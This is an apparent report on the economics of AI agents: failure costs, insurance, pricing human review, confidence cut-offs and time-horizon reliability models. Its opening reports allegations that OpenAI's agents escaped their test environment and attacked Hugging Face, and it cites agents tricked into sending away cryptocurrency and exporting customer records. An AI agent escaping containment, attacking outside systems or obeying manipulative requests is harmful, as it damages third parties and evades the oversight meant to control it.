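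Courts can move some of that cost back to the agent's owner. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that outsiders should not have to pay to protect themselves from an AI company's unsafe experiments. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices it objects to (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

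These are allegations, and California may not win, but the remedies it seeks show that the legal part of a failure's cost can be large even when the direct harm is small. A demand for profits depends on what the defendant earned rather than what the victim lost, and an order to change how a company works could cost more than either compensation or the profits. The CMA's maximum fine similarly rises with a company's turnover.

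What a company knew beforehand also matters. California alleges that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable and that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped their test environment. So if a shop's audit finds a fault and nobody acts on it, the finding can strengthen a later case against the shop.

### How an average can mislead

If one run in 10,000 ends in a $1 million loss, that adds $100 to the average cost of a run. The 95% agent that seemed to cost $11 a refund unsupervised would then cost $111, far more than the clerk's $44 (assuming she couldn't cause the same loss). Its average failure would cost about $2,200 instead of $200, and the review threshold would rise from 96.5% to 99.7% if the reviewer caught the rare failure as often as any other.

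The shop's own records would probably not show the $1 million loss. A trial of 2,000 refunds has an 82% chance of not including it, and the shop would then estimate the cost of a failure at $200. The shop would have to run about 30,000 refunds for a 95% chance of seeing the loss at least once.

The shop can estimate rare losses better by listing the money, data and systems the agent can access, working out the worst thing it could do with each, and attaching a price and a rough probability. Wang and colleagues describe two incidents that give some idea of the scale. Fraudsters tricked a trading agent into sending away about $106,200 in cryptocurrency, and a financial firm's agent exported 45,000 customer records in response to a request that looked like routine administration.

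The probabilities will be guesses, but even a rough guess can be enough. A one-in-100,000 chance of losing $1 million adds $10 to the expected cost of every run, as much as all the 95% agent's ordinary failures combined.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

Copies of an agent run on the same model with the same instructions, so a request that confuses one will probably confuse them all, whereas human clerks usually misread a policy in different ways and on different days. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly calibrated AI camera on a production line. It could pass a whole defective batch before anyone noticed, and the maker would face thousands of identical claims where it might have had one.

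Failures that share a cause can ruin a firm without changing its expected cost. Suppose a shop's agent handles 1,000 refunds a day and fails on 1% of them, at $200 a failure. The expected loss is $2,000 a day. If the failures are independent, there are about ten a day and very rarely more than 20, so the loss seldom exceeds $4,000. If they all come from one flaw that spoils every refund on one day in 100, the shop loses $200,000 on that day and nothing on the others, which is still an average of $2,000 a day. A shop with $150,000 in reserve could survive the independent failures if its profits covered the average loss, but the shared flaw would bankrupt it on the first bad day. Its chance of getting through a year without a bad day is less than 3%.

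Most agents will fall somewhere between these extremes. The break-even formula uses only averages, so it gives the same answer for both, but a bankrupt shop can't collect the savings from later runs. A firm that could be ruined also needs to check whether it could survive the most the agent might lose before someone stops it. At 1,000 refunds a day and $200 a failure, a flaw that made every refund fail would use up the $150,000 reserve in 18 hours. The shop must be able to notice and stop such a failure well before then, or give the agent fewer refunds to handle.

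### What insurers cover and exclude

Insurance is the usual protection against a loss too large to survive, but it works best when claims arrive separately and average out. Lyons explains that insurers find it hard to price AI errors that can cause thousands of claims at once, with little past experience to go on. Traditional policies used to cover many AI losses because they didn't mention AI, which lawyers call "silent AI".

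In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms behind most American general liability policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One of them, form CG4047, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines broadly enough to include most current agents. The exclusion would make little difference if an agent issued a wrong refund, which falls into none of these categories, but it could matter a great deal if the same agent told a customer that a faulty heater was safe to use.

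*Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November such exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies. Policies that don't mention AI are not necessarily safer for the buyer, because their silence could lead to disputed claims (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). The chief executive of Marsh, an insurance broker, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

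Other insurers have begun to sell explicit cover. Insurance Journal's *Coalition Unveils New Affirmative AI Coverage Endorsements* (2026) describes additions to a cyber insurer's policies that expand and confirm its cover for AI. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) describes a separate policy for American businesses that use agents, on sale from January 1, 2027. Its list of possible cover resembles the table of failure costs:

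- investigating and containing an incident
- correcting or withdrawing wrong output and telling the people who received it
- money that the business cannot recover
- usage charges from an agent stuck in a loop
- claims by outsiders, and some fines where the law allows insurance for them

The list doesn't include losses from customers who quietly leave, so the shop should assume it will bear those losses unless the policy says otherwise. It should also check its contract with the agent's supplier, because the failure cost includes any loss that neither the supplier nor an insurer has agreed to pay.

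To include insurance in the break-even calculation, the shop reduces its failure cost by the amount the insurer would pay and adds the premium per run to the agent's running cost. The premium will normally be more than the average loss it replaces, because the insurer has to cover its expenses and make a profit. Insuring against the one-in-10,000 loss of $1 million would therefore cost more than $100 per refund, compared with $44 for the clerk to do the whole job. At that price, the shop should reconsider whether a refund agent needs access to anything worth $1 million.

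## Price human review and decide which cases get it

Most reviews find nothing wrong. If the agent gets 95% of refunds right and the clerk catches 80% of its failures, she has to check an average of 25 refunds to catch one failure. At $5 a check, each catch costs the shop $125, which is worth paying at the earlier prices because it saves $180. If the agent improves to 99%, she has to check an average of 125 refunds per catch, and each catch costs $625.

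The price of catching one failure is therefore

*r* / ((1 − *p*) × *d*)

and review pays if this is less than *L* − *f*, which is the review threshold in another form. The shop can lower the price by making checks quicker or more thorough, or by pointing the clerk at refunds that are more likely to be wrong.

### Measure the review cost and the catch rate

Most of the cost of human review is the reviewer's time. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) reports review times from a US state that checks applications for food assistance before paying out. Experienced caseworkers took under five minutes to check an applicant's income, and the state estimated that a broader check of the case would take about 7.5 minutes. At the paper's assumed labor cost of $40 an hour, the income check costs up to $3.33 and the broader check costs $5.

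Which check is better depends on how reliable the agent is. Suppose a quick check of a refund catches 60% of failures, and a longer one catches 80% but costs $1.67 more. If the agent is 95% reliable, the longer check saves another $1.80 per refund, so it is just worth using. If the agent is 96% reliable, the longer check saves only another $1.44, so the shop should use the quick one.

The shop should also count the cost of correct refunds that the clerk wrongly rejects. If she rejects 3% of them and each mistake costs $20 to sort out, that adds an average of 57 cents to the cost of reviewing a refund from the 95% agent.

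The catch rate is harder to measure, because a failure that the clerk misses looks like any other approval. The shop can ask an expert to recheck refunds that she has approved, but most of those are correct, so the expert has to recheck many to find a few misses. Alternatively, two clerks can check the same refunds separately. If the first clerk finds 30 failures and the second finds 24 of those 30, the second clerk's catch rate is about 80%. This estimate will be too high if both clerks tend to miss the same failures, which is likely when some are much harder to spot than others.

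The usual shortcut is to plant errors. The shop takes some correct refunds, adds the kinds of errors the agent has made before, blocks their payment and mixes them into the clerk's queue. Because the shop knows where the errors are, it can count how many she finds.

Planting errors also helps when natural errors are scarce. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives an example about AI graders that applies equally to people. If 2% of items are defective, a random sample of 100 contains about two defects, so one miss changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. With 40 defects in the test, one miss changes it by 2.5 points.

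Planted errors can make a reviewer look better than she is. She will catch more of them if they are cruder than the agent's own mistakes, and if every fifth refund contains one, she will expect errors and look harder than usual. The shop should therefore copy the agent's real mistakes and plant them rarely. With so few planted errors, a good estimate may take weeks.

It should also look at which errors she catches. Suppose that among 50 failures, 45 cost $50 each and five cost $1,550 each, for an average of $200. If the clerk catches 40 of the cheap ones and none of the expensive ones, her catch rate is 80%, and the formula puts her savings at $7,200. Her actual savings are $1,200, and it cost $5,000 to review the 1,000 refunds.

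### When checking costs nearly as much as the work

The cost of checking an agent's work can determine whether the agent is worth using. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) argues that this cost keeps AI out of regulated firms more than the frequency of errors does. The study tested four models on six kinds of document work from financial services, such as extracting a fund's terms or reconciling an account. Each model worked in three ways: doing only the task, doing the task while citing sources and stating its confidence in each answer, and doing all of that and then checking its own work.

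Ahuja then estimated how much of the output a person would have to review to leave no more than 1% of it wrong. The reviewer would start with the lowest-confidence answers and stop at a cut-off, which Ahuja chose using half the cases and tested on the other half.

| What the AI did | Accuracy | Share needing review | Tests that met the 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 96.2% | 100% | 20 of 20 |
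| Task, sources and confidence | 94.8% | 49% | 17 of 20 |
| All of these, plus a self-check | 94.8% | 44% | 16 of 20 |

Asking for sources and confidence halved the amount of review, although accuracy was slightly lower. Without stated confidence, the reviewer had no way to decide which answers to skip. Self-checking sent 44% of answers to review, but its cut-offs probably let too many errors through, because even cut-offs chosen with perfect hindsight would have had to send 47%.

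The study gives weaker support to the claim that checking matters more than accuracy. Of the 72 combinations of model, task and method, 57 produced a fully correct result on at least one case, but 25 of those failed a stricter test of accuracy, consistency, sourcing and confidence. Inaccuracy was among the reasons in 22 of the 25, so a firm using those tools would still have had to worry about mistakes.

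Ahuja's more useful idea is to compare the cost of checking a result with the cost of producing it. AI can save money even if someone reviews everything, provided that checking is much cheaper, as when a person compares an extracted fee with the document, and doesn't mean making the same judgment again. Ahuja argues for this ratio without measuring it, but the refund figures show its effect. If a check costs $5, having the clerk review every refund the agent handles costs less than having her do the work herself, as long as the agent's success rate is above 32%. If a check costs $35, the agent needs a success rate of about 86%, and at that rate letting it work alone would cost even less.

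### Why reviewers check less than they should

The calculation so far assumes that the clerk does the checks the shop pays for. She may have good reasons of her own to skip them. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who decides whether to give a task to AI and how much effort to spend checking the result. More effort catches more errors, but each extra bit catches less than the last. In this report's notation, the worker's gain from checking with effort *s* is

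(1 − *p*) × *d*(*s*) × *V* − *r*(*s*)

where *d*(*s*) is her catch rate at that effort, *r*(*s*) is what the effort costs her, and *V* is what catching an error is worth to her after the trouble of redoing the task. Her employer usually has more to lose from an error and so would put a higher value on catching it. She therefore checks less than her employer would like, even if she is perfectly rational and knows exactly how good the AI is.

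A better agent can then produce worse results. Suppose that catching a wrong refund saves the shop $180 but spares the clerk blame she values at $30, and that each check takes effort she values at $2. If the agent is right 90% of the time, a check spares her an average of $2.40 in blame, so she does it, and 2% of refunds go out wrong. If the agent is right 95% of the time, a check spares her only $1.20, so she stops checking, and 5% go out wrong.

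In the model, a small change in a worker's skill or the AI's can switch her between delegating all of her tasks and delegating none, because her payoff rises or falls steadily with the share she delegates. In the paper's main numerical example, the worker gets 75% of tasks right and the AI gets 65%. If she is poor at checking and a task takes her two units of effort, she gains 0.6 units by delegating it unchecked, and her employer loses 2.0.

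Huang and colleagues find that more workers check when they are paid for visible checking. A shop could pay clerks for finding planted errors, which is harder to fake than opening each refund and clicking "approve".

Huang and colleagues also apply their model to one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases with and without AI. The clinician got 17 right alone and 15 right with the AI, which got 14 right by itself. From these results and the time spent, they infer that checking took 62% as long as doing the whole job and caught 9.3% of the AI's errors, which would make review slow and nearly useless. The catch rate is better treated as an example of the method than as a typical rate, because it depends on a single extra correct case and the calculation assumes that the clinician never changed a correct AI answer to a wrong one.

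People also check less without deciding to. After seeing a machine get things right many times, they stop looking closely, which researchers call complacency. A clerk who has approved 200 correct refunds in a row has little reason to expect an error in the next one.

In 2007, the psychologists Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon combined earlier experiments on imperfect diagnostic aids, such as alarms that sometimes fail to sound or go off for no reason. They found that when an aid's reliability was below about 70%, people tended to do worse with it than without it. That figure comes from diagnostic aids and may not be the right threshold for AI agents.

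A shop can't use that 70% figure to decide when to let an agent work alone. The experiments compared people doing a job with and without an aid, whereas an agent does the job itself and produces a finished refund rather than a warning. The figure also doesn't account for the cost of mistakes. The review threshold for the refund agent ranged from 37.5% to 99.97%, depending on what a failure cost.

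More recent research gives another reason to test reviewers instead of trusting them. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which covered 106 studies and found that, on average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone. Review may still help, because the average covers many kinds of task and the better of the two is a demanding standard. But a reviewer can make results worse by overruling correct answers, which a catch rate doesn't show, so the shop should also measure how many refund decisions are correct after review.

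Too much work has a similar effect to complacency. At 7.5 minutes each, a clerk can check 64 refunds in an eight-hour day. If the shop sends her 192, she has 2.5 minutes for each. She will catch more failures than she would by checking 64 only if her catch rate stays above 27%, a third of its usual level. Below that, the shop would do better to let her check 64 properly and issue the rest without review.

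### Let the agent act alone above a confidence cut-off

The shop can choose which refunds she checks by applying the review threshold to each one separately, as Chow's rule does. Suppose the agent's chance of getting a particular refund right is *p*ᵢ and a failure on it would cost *L*ᵢ. The agent should act alone if

*p*ᵢ > 1 − *r* / (*d*(*L*ᵢ − *f*))

and otherwise escalate the refund to the clerk. The cut-off depends on how much is at stake. If a failure would cost $60, the agent needs to be only 84.4% sure. At $600, it needs to be 98.9% sure. Below about $26, the clerk shouldn't look at the refund however doubtful it is.

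The clerk's catch rate may also be lower on doubtful refunds, because what confuses the agent may confuse her too. If she catches only 40% of failures on these refunds, and each failure would cost $200, checking a refund pays only if the agent's chance of getting it wrong is above 6.9%. At her usual catch rate, the threshold is 3.5%.

The rule needs a real probability, but the agent can supply only a score. Suppose the shop compares the confidence that a 95% agent stated on 1,000 past refunds with how many it got right:

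| Stated confidence | Refunds | Actually right | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 600 | 99.5% | 3 |
| 95% | 250 | 98% | 5 |
| 90% | 150 | 72% | 42 |

With a cut-off of 96.5%, a shop that treated the scores as actual success rates would review the bottom two groups, spending $1,250 on the middle group to save $720. If it used the real success rates instead, it would review only the bottom group, and its average cost would fall from $6.23 to $5.70 a refund.

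The scores in this table are badly wrong, but they put the refunds in the right order, so the shop can correct them from its own records. Chatrath and colleagues point out that a cut-off needs scores that rank cases well, and that the scores have to match real success rates only if someone uses them as probabilities. The break-even rule does use them this way, so a shop that applies it needs either an agent with accurate scores or a table like this one to convert them. The shop should redo the table after the agent changes.

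### What happened when researchers chose cut-offs in advance

Chatrath and colleagues tested selective review with 16 AI systems and 750 questions about patients' records. One question was whether an intensive care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and stated its confidence. The researchers used half the questions to find the confidence cut-off that sent the fewest cases to a person while keeping the combined success rate at least five percentage points above a target. They then tested the same cut-off on the other half. It passed only if the lower end of their estimate for the combined success rate met the target.

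The margin matters because a cut-off that just reaches the target on past cases has often done so partly by luck. Across all the targets tested, 95% of the policies passed with the margin, compared with 46% without it.

Two systems with almost the same accuracy needed different amounts of human review. Without review, GPT-5.4 got 72.8% of verdicts right and Claude Sonnet 5 got 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, a person had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, because Sonnet 5's confidence better predicted which of its verdicts were wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro's confidence took only five different values, and no cut-off met the selection rule without sending every case to a person.

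Chatrath and colleagues assumed that a person would get 90% of the escalated cases right, but nobody in the study reviewed those cases. Their results depend heavily on that assumption. When they lowered it to 80%, the average share of cases needing review rose from 53.0% to 76.3%. At 80%, 311 of the 496 policies (one for each system at each of 31 targets) sent every case to a person.

Less accurate reviewers must handle more cases to reach the same overall success rate, because each case they review raises it by less. Suppose a system gets 72.5% of cases right and escalates cases to reviewers at random. To reach 76% overall, it must escalate 20% of cases if reviewers get 90% right, but 47% if they get 80% right.

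A shop could easily misjudge its own reviewers by that much. If an agent is right on half the cases it escalates, and reviewers never make a correct answer wrong, then reviewers with a 90% success rate catch 80% of the agent's failures, and reviewers with an 80% success rate catch 60%. A few dozen planted errors might not be enough to tell these two catch rates apart.

The study's targets also don't account for financial costs. A company that can estimate what a failure costs should set its cut-off with the break-even rule, but it can still choose the cut-off on one set of cases and test it on another, as the study did.

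### Use spot checks to measure errors

Random checks prevent few failures. If the clerk checks 50 of 1,000 refunds at random before payment, she catches about two of the agent's 50 failures. If she checks 50 from the bottom group in the table instead, she catches about 11.

Only a random check shows how often the agent fails overall. A shop that reviews only doubtful refunds never sees the agent's confident mistakes, and if these became more common, its records would look the same. The shop should therefore also audit a small random sample of the refunds that go out unreviewed.

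The clerk will miss some failures in the sample too, so the shop has to correct for her catch rate. If she catches 80% of failures and finds them in 4% of the refunds she samples, the true failure rate is about 5%.

America's food assistance program, SNAP, uses both kinds of check. Every month, state auditors take a random sample of households that receive benefits, interview them again and go back through their files. The federal government uses the results to estimate the share of benefits each state pays out wrongly. The estimate shows how large a state's problem is, but the audits correct only a tiny part of it. To prevent errors, some states also have experienced staff check selected cases before any money goes out. From October 2027, states with a measured error rate of 6% or more must pay part of the cost of benefits.

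### Tell the reviewer where to look

Chohlas-Wood used records from those audits to simulate how states could get below 6% most cheaply. With risk scores, a statistical model ranks cases by how likely they are to contain an error, and reviewers search the riskiest ones. With AI flags, a language model reads each file and points to a specific problem, such as a pay stub that doesn't match the income a caseworker entered. Reviewers can also use both, checking flagged cases in order of risk and then searching risky unflagged cases.

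Of the 27 states and districts that started at 6% or above, combining risk scores with AI flags brought 26 below 6%. Risk scores alone did so for 25, and AI flags alone for 19. Where the combination and risk scores alone both succeeded, risk scores alone typically cost about seven times as much.

Much of this gap comes from what Chohlas-Wood assumed about the checks. Checking a flag takes five minutes, 80% of flags point to real errors, and the reviewer corrects 80% of those, so each correction takes about eight minutes on average. Without a flag, searching one part of a file takes ten minutes and finds an error half the time when there is one. If one part in five contains an error, finding an error this way takes 100 minutes on average.

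Nobody has yet shown that AI can flag these errors so reliably, and the costs exclude building the system. Still, the combination stayed cheaper in most places when Chohlas-Wood varied assumptions such as how long each check takes and how often it succeeds. A firmer limit is that AI can't flag what isn't in the file. If an applicant never mentions a second job, there may be nothing to flag. In the simulation, this limit kept Massachusetts above 6% when it used AI flags alone.

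A refund shop could use the same idea by having the agent show the clerk the order, the relevant line of the returns policy and the reason for its doubt. She would check cases faster and probably catch more of the problems the agent flags. But she might pay less attention to errors the agent doesn't flag, so the shop should plant some of those too.

### Choose which steps need a person

For a longer job, the shop can also escalate single steps. *The Stochastic Gap* (Pal and Bhattacharya, 2026) proposes sending a step to a person if the company has seen too few similar steps, a large amount of money is involved, or the right next action is unclear. It measures how unclear the next action is from what employees did next in the past. Two equally common actions make one bit of uncertainty, and four make two bits.

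The rule was tested on a multinational company's records of 251,734 purchases, most of which took several steps. With a limit of two bits, 72.2% of steps could go ahead without a person, but only 49.6% of purchases could run from start to finish without one. With a limit of 1.5 bits, the figures were 53.3% and 7.1%. A business that counts only automated steps can therefore greatly overestimate how many jobs need no human review.

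Their formula for the average cost of a job is

*c*ₐ*T* + (*c*ₕ − *c*ₐ)*E* + *λW*

where *T* is the average number of steps, *E* is how many go to a person and *W* is how many the agent gets wrong alone. An unsupervised step costs *c*ₐ, an escalated one costs *c*ₕ, and each unsupervised error costs *λ*.

Pal and Bhattacharya tested the rule by building a simple simulated agent from the earlier purchases and running it on the later ones. Tightening the limit from 2.0 to 1.5 bits raised the average number of escalated steps per purchase from 2.26 to 3.02 and the share of purchases completed correctly from 49.6% to 55.6%. If each escalation costs $5, each extra correct purchase costs about $63, which is worthwhile if a failed purchase costs $200.

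The true price is probably higher, because the test counted every escalated step as correct. It also counted the agent's step as wrong whenever it differed from an employee's, even if both were reasonable. The uncertainty measure has the same weakness, because it is based on how much employees' choices varied, which may have little to do with how often a modern agent would go wrong.

Recent errors may be another useful signal. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) predicted coding agents' errors better when they took account of earlier errors in the same session. The evidence is preliminary, since the test sessions contained only 52 errors and the labels were provisional. But if one failure raises the chance of another from 2% to 4%, the risk for the next refunds exceeds the 3.5% at which checking is worth its cost. The clerk should then check every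 refund until the failure rate comes back down.

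## Work out what step reliability means for a whole task

The break-even formula uses the success rate for a whole task. The shop can measure this for refunds because it handles many of them, but it closes its monthly accounts only 12 times a year. Suppose closing the accounts takes 100 steps, such as matching a payment to an order or correcting a stock figure, and the supplier reports that the agent gets 99% of steps right. On the simplest assumptions, the agent would close the accounts correctly only about one month in three.

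### Multiply the steps together

If every step has the same reliability, *s*, and the task has *n* steps, the success rate is

*p* = *s*^*n*

Two steps at 99% both go right 98% of the time, and the losses mount up over longer tasks:

| Step reliability | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

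To keep the same success rate over ten times as many steps, the agent can fail only about a tenth as often on each step.

The shop can also start from the success rate it needs and work out the step reliability:

*s* = *p*^(1/*n*)

To complete a 100-step task correctly 95% of the time, an agent needs a step reliability of about 99.95%, or one bad step in 1,950. Dividing the failure rate the shop can accept by the number of steps gives nearly the same answer, since 5% divided by 100 is 0.05%, or one bad step in 2,000. If an uncaught error in the accounts costs $20,000 and the other costs are the same as for refunds, the agent can work alone only if it gets no more than about one set of accounts in 3,200 wrong. Over 100 steps, that allows about one bad step in 320,000.

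The same formula gives the longest task an agent can do at a chosen success rate *p*. With step reliability *s*, that length is ln *p* / ln *s* steps, where ln is the natural logarithm. At 99% step reliability, an agent has about a 50% chance of finishing a 69-step task and a 95% chance of finishing a five-step task. At 99.9%, those lengths rise to 693 and 51 steps.

Small gains in step reliability therefore matter more than they seem to, as *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out. If an agent's step reliability improves from 99.46% to 99.73%, the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing doubles from 128 steps to 256. A buyer who tested both versions on single steps would barely notice the difference.

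### Check the assumptions

The calculation assumes that steps fail independently and are equally hard, that the agent never recovers from a mistake, and that every step is essential. A manager should check each assumption before trusting the answer.

The formula can be far off when steps don't fail independently. Suppose an agent misreads the accounting rules at the start of one run in 100 and gets every step of that run wrong, but makes no other mistakes. It gets 99% of steps right and completes 99% of tasks, whereas the formula predicts 36.6% for a 100-step task. Reliability can also drop as a run goes on, which makes the formula too optimistic. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), for example, one model completed 75.8% of short tasks but only 22.2% of tasks about four times as long, where the formula predicted 33.0%.

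Differences in difficulty between steps barely change the whole task's success rate, but they do change which steps the shop should fix first. Suppose 99 steps are 99.99% reliable and one, deciding how to treat a disputed payment, is 90% reliable. The success rate is 89%, almost the same as if every step had the average reliability. Perfecting the 99 easy steps would raise the success rate by only one point, while giving the hard step to a clerk who always gets it right would raise it to 99%.

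The other two assumptions make the agent seem less reliable than it is. If it corrects half of its mistakes, its step reliability rises from 99% to 99.5%, and its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 61%. If only 20 of the 100 steps can spoil the accounts, the success rate is 82% even without corrections.

### Replace steps with human working time

What counts as a step is often unclear. One agent might read a bank statement in one action, while another takes 40. Human working time is a more consistent measure, and METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses it to compare agents. METR gives agents a set of mostly software tasks and estimates how long each one takes a skilled person, usually by timing people on it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time. The agent usually finishes much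 faster than the person.

A task's length is the length of one connected piece of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that 1,000 separate one-hour math problems count as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. By the same rule, processing 1,000 refunds is a short task done 1,000 times. Closing the accounts, however, is one long task because an early mistake carries through to the final totals.

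Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long patients or machines last, offers a simple explanation of why agents do worse on longer tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate. In each minute of human working time, it has the same chance of failing, provided it hasn't failed already. If *H* is the 50% horizon, the success rate on a task of length *t* is

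*p* = 2^(−*t*/*H*)

This is the step formula with minutes in place of steps. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so Ord describes *H* as the agent's half-life. An agent with a half-life of one working day has a 50% chance of completing a one-day task and a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any other success rate:

*t* = *H* × ln(1/*p*) / ln 2

For an 80% success rate, ln(1/0.8) is 0.223. Dividing that by ln 2, which is 0.693, gives 0.32, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon is about 1/7 of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon is 1/69, and the 99.9% horizon is 1/693.

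Ord checked the first of these conversions against METR's estimates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio is about a quarter, which was close enough to the predicted third given how noisy the measurements were. Ord also found that his curve fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own, although his has one adjustable number instead of two. He called the evidence suggestive and left open whether the pattern would hold for other kinds of work. The pattern may well vary, since *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that task type affected how quickly success fell with length almost as much as the choice of model did.

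### Let the hazard rate change

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted METR's results with a Weibull curve, which has an extra number, *k*, that lets the hazard rate change:

*p* = 2^(−(*t*/*H*)^*k*)

When *k* is 1, the hazard rate is constant and the formula is the same as Ord's. The hazard rate rises when *k* is above 1, as it does for a machine part that wears out, and falls when *k* is below 1. When *k* is 0.6, for example, the hazard rate drops by about 24% each time the working time doubles.

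*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reports that Hamilton found a *k* of about 0.37 for humans and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. The result changed Ord's mind, and in February 2026 he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate. He was convinced because *k* was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have convinced him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

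This makes a large difference at high success rates. The table shows the longest task that an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours could complete at each success rate:

| Success rate | Constant hazard | Weibull, *k* = 0.9 | Weibull, *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours 9 min | 4 hours 32 min | 2 hours 25 min |
| 90% | 2 hours 26 min | 1 hour 58 min | 42 min |
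| 95% | 71 min | 53 min | 13 min |
| 99% | 14 min | 9 min | 50 seconds |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 40 seconds | 1 second |

A falling hazard rate is bad for anyone who needs high reliability. If two agents have the same 50% horizon, the one with the falling hazard rate has more of its failures early on, so it is riskier on short tasks but does better on long ones. On a 64-hour task, the agent in the table would succeed 6% of the time with a constant hazard rate and 20% of the time with a falling one (*k* = 0.6).

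Human results show the same pattern more strongly. The people METR tested succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. If their hazard rate were constant, their success rate on 12-hour tasks would be about 0.4%, but it was above 20%. A Weibull curve with *k* = 0.37 gives 22%. Ord suggested in 2025 that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, though he noted that mixing people of different abilities could produce the same curve.

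### Separate hard tasks from risky minutes

A similar mixture could explain the agents' results. Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy, with a half-life of 32 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of two hours. The agent's average success rate is 73% on two-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant hazard rate, the average would be 28% on eight-hour tasks, but it is 45% because the agent still completes most of the easy ones. Someone who saw only the averages would conclude that the hazard rate falls, although it is constant within every task.

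*Within-task hazards of AI agents* argues that researchers can't use horizon curves to distinguish between these two explanations and need repeated runs of the same tasks instead. Ord had raised the problem himself in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

Good evidence shows that AI systems' reliability varies greatly between tasks of the same length. METR reports that GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. If success depended only on a task's length and repeated runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should have been all successes or all failures, but 83%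 were. These results don't rule out a hazard rate that also falls within each task, but they show that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to reliability on any single task.

The explanation matters when a business decides what to check. If the hazard rate falls during a run, a clerk should check the early steps most carefully. If the curve comes from a mixture, the later steps are as risky as the early ones, and the business would do better to sort its jobs by difficulty and give the agent only the easy ones. In the example above, the 99% horizon is 28 minutes for easy tasks and less than two minutes for hard ones.

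### Why nobody knows the 99% horizon

METR itself uses a third curve, the logistic:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*b*)

Here *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon at any success rate is

*t* = *H* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*b*)

If *b* is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon is 1/99 of it.

These curves can give nearly the same success rates for medium-length tasks, where agents succeed on some and fail on others, but different rates for very short tasks. Ord reports that the 99% horizon from the logistic curve is about 20 times as long as the one from the Weibull curve. If the Weibull curve gave 50 seconds, the logistic curve would give about 17 minutes.

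The data don't show which curve is right. The logistic fits slightly better, but Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data. When METR tested several curves on groups of tasks left out of the fitting, the Weibull and most versions of the logistic did about equally well.

Even with the logistic curve, a few failures on easy tasks can change the estimated horizons a lot. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success for Claude Opus 4.6, the curve became steeper because it no longer had to fit failures on easy tasks. This lowered the model's 50% horizon from 12 hours to nine and raised its 80% horizon from about 70 minutes to over two hours. By the formula above, the 99% horizon would rise from about 19 seconds to about four minutes.

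Researchers disagree even about the 80% horizon. METR put it at 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis that allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, put it at less than a minute. A statistician who works with METR replied that his own statistical model, which also allowed for such differences, gave recent AI models 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The two results may differ partly because of how each analysis handled tasks that no person had completed, for which METR has only estimated times. Every horizon also depends on how long the tasks take people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that if those times were consistently off by as much as one person usually differs from another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

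The formulas also assume that shorter tasks are easier. Nguyen and Fithian found that the difficulty of METR's tasks for AI systems hardly changes between two and 30 minutes of human time. Several of the 95% and 99% horizons in the table fall in that range, so cutting a half-hour job down to five minutes may improve an agent's success rate much less than any of the curves predicts.

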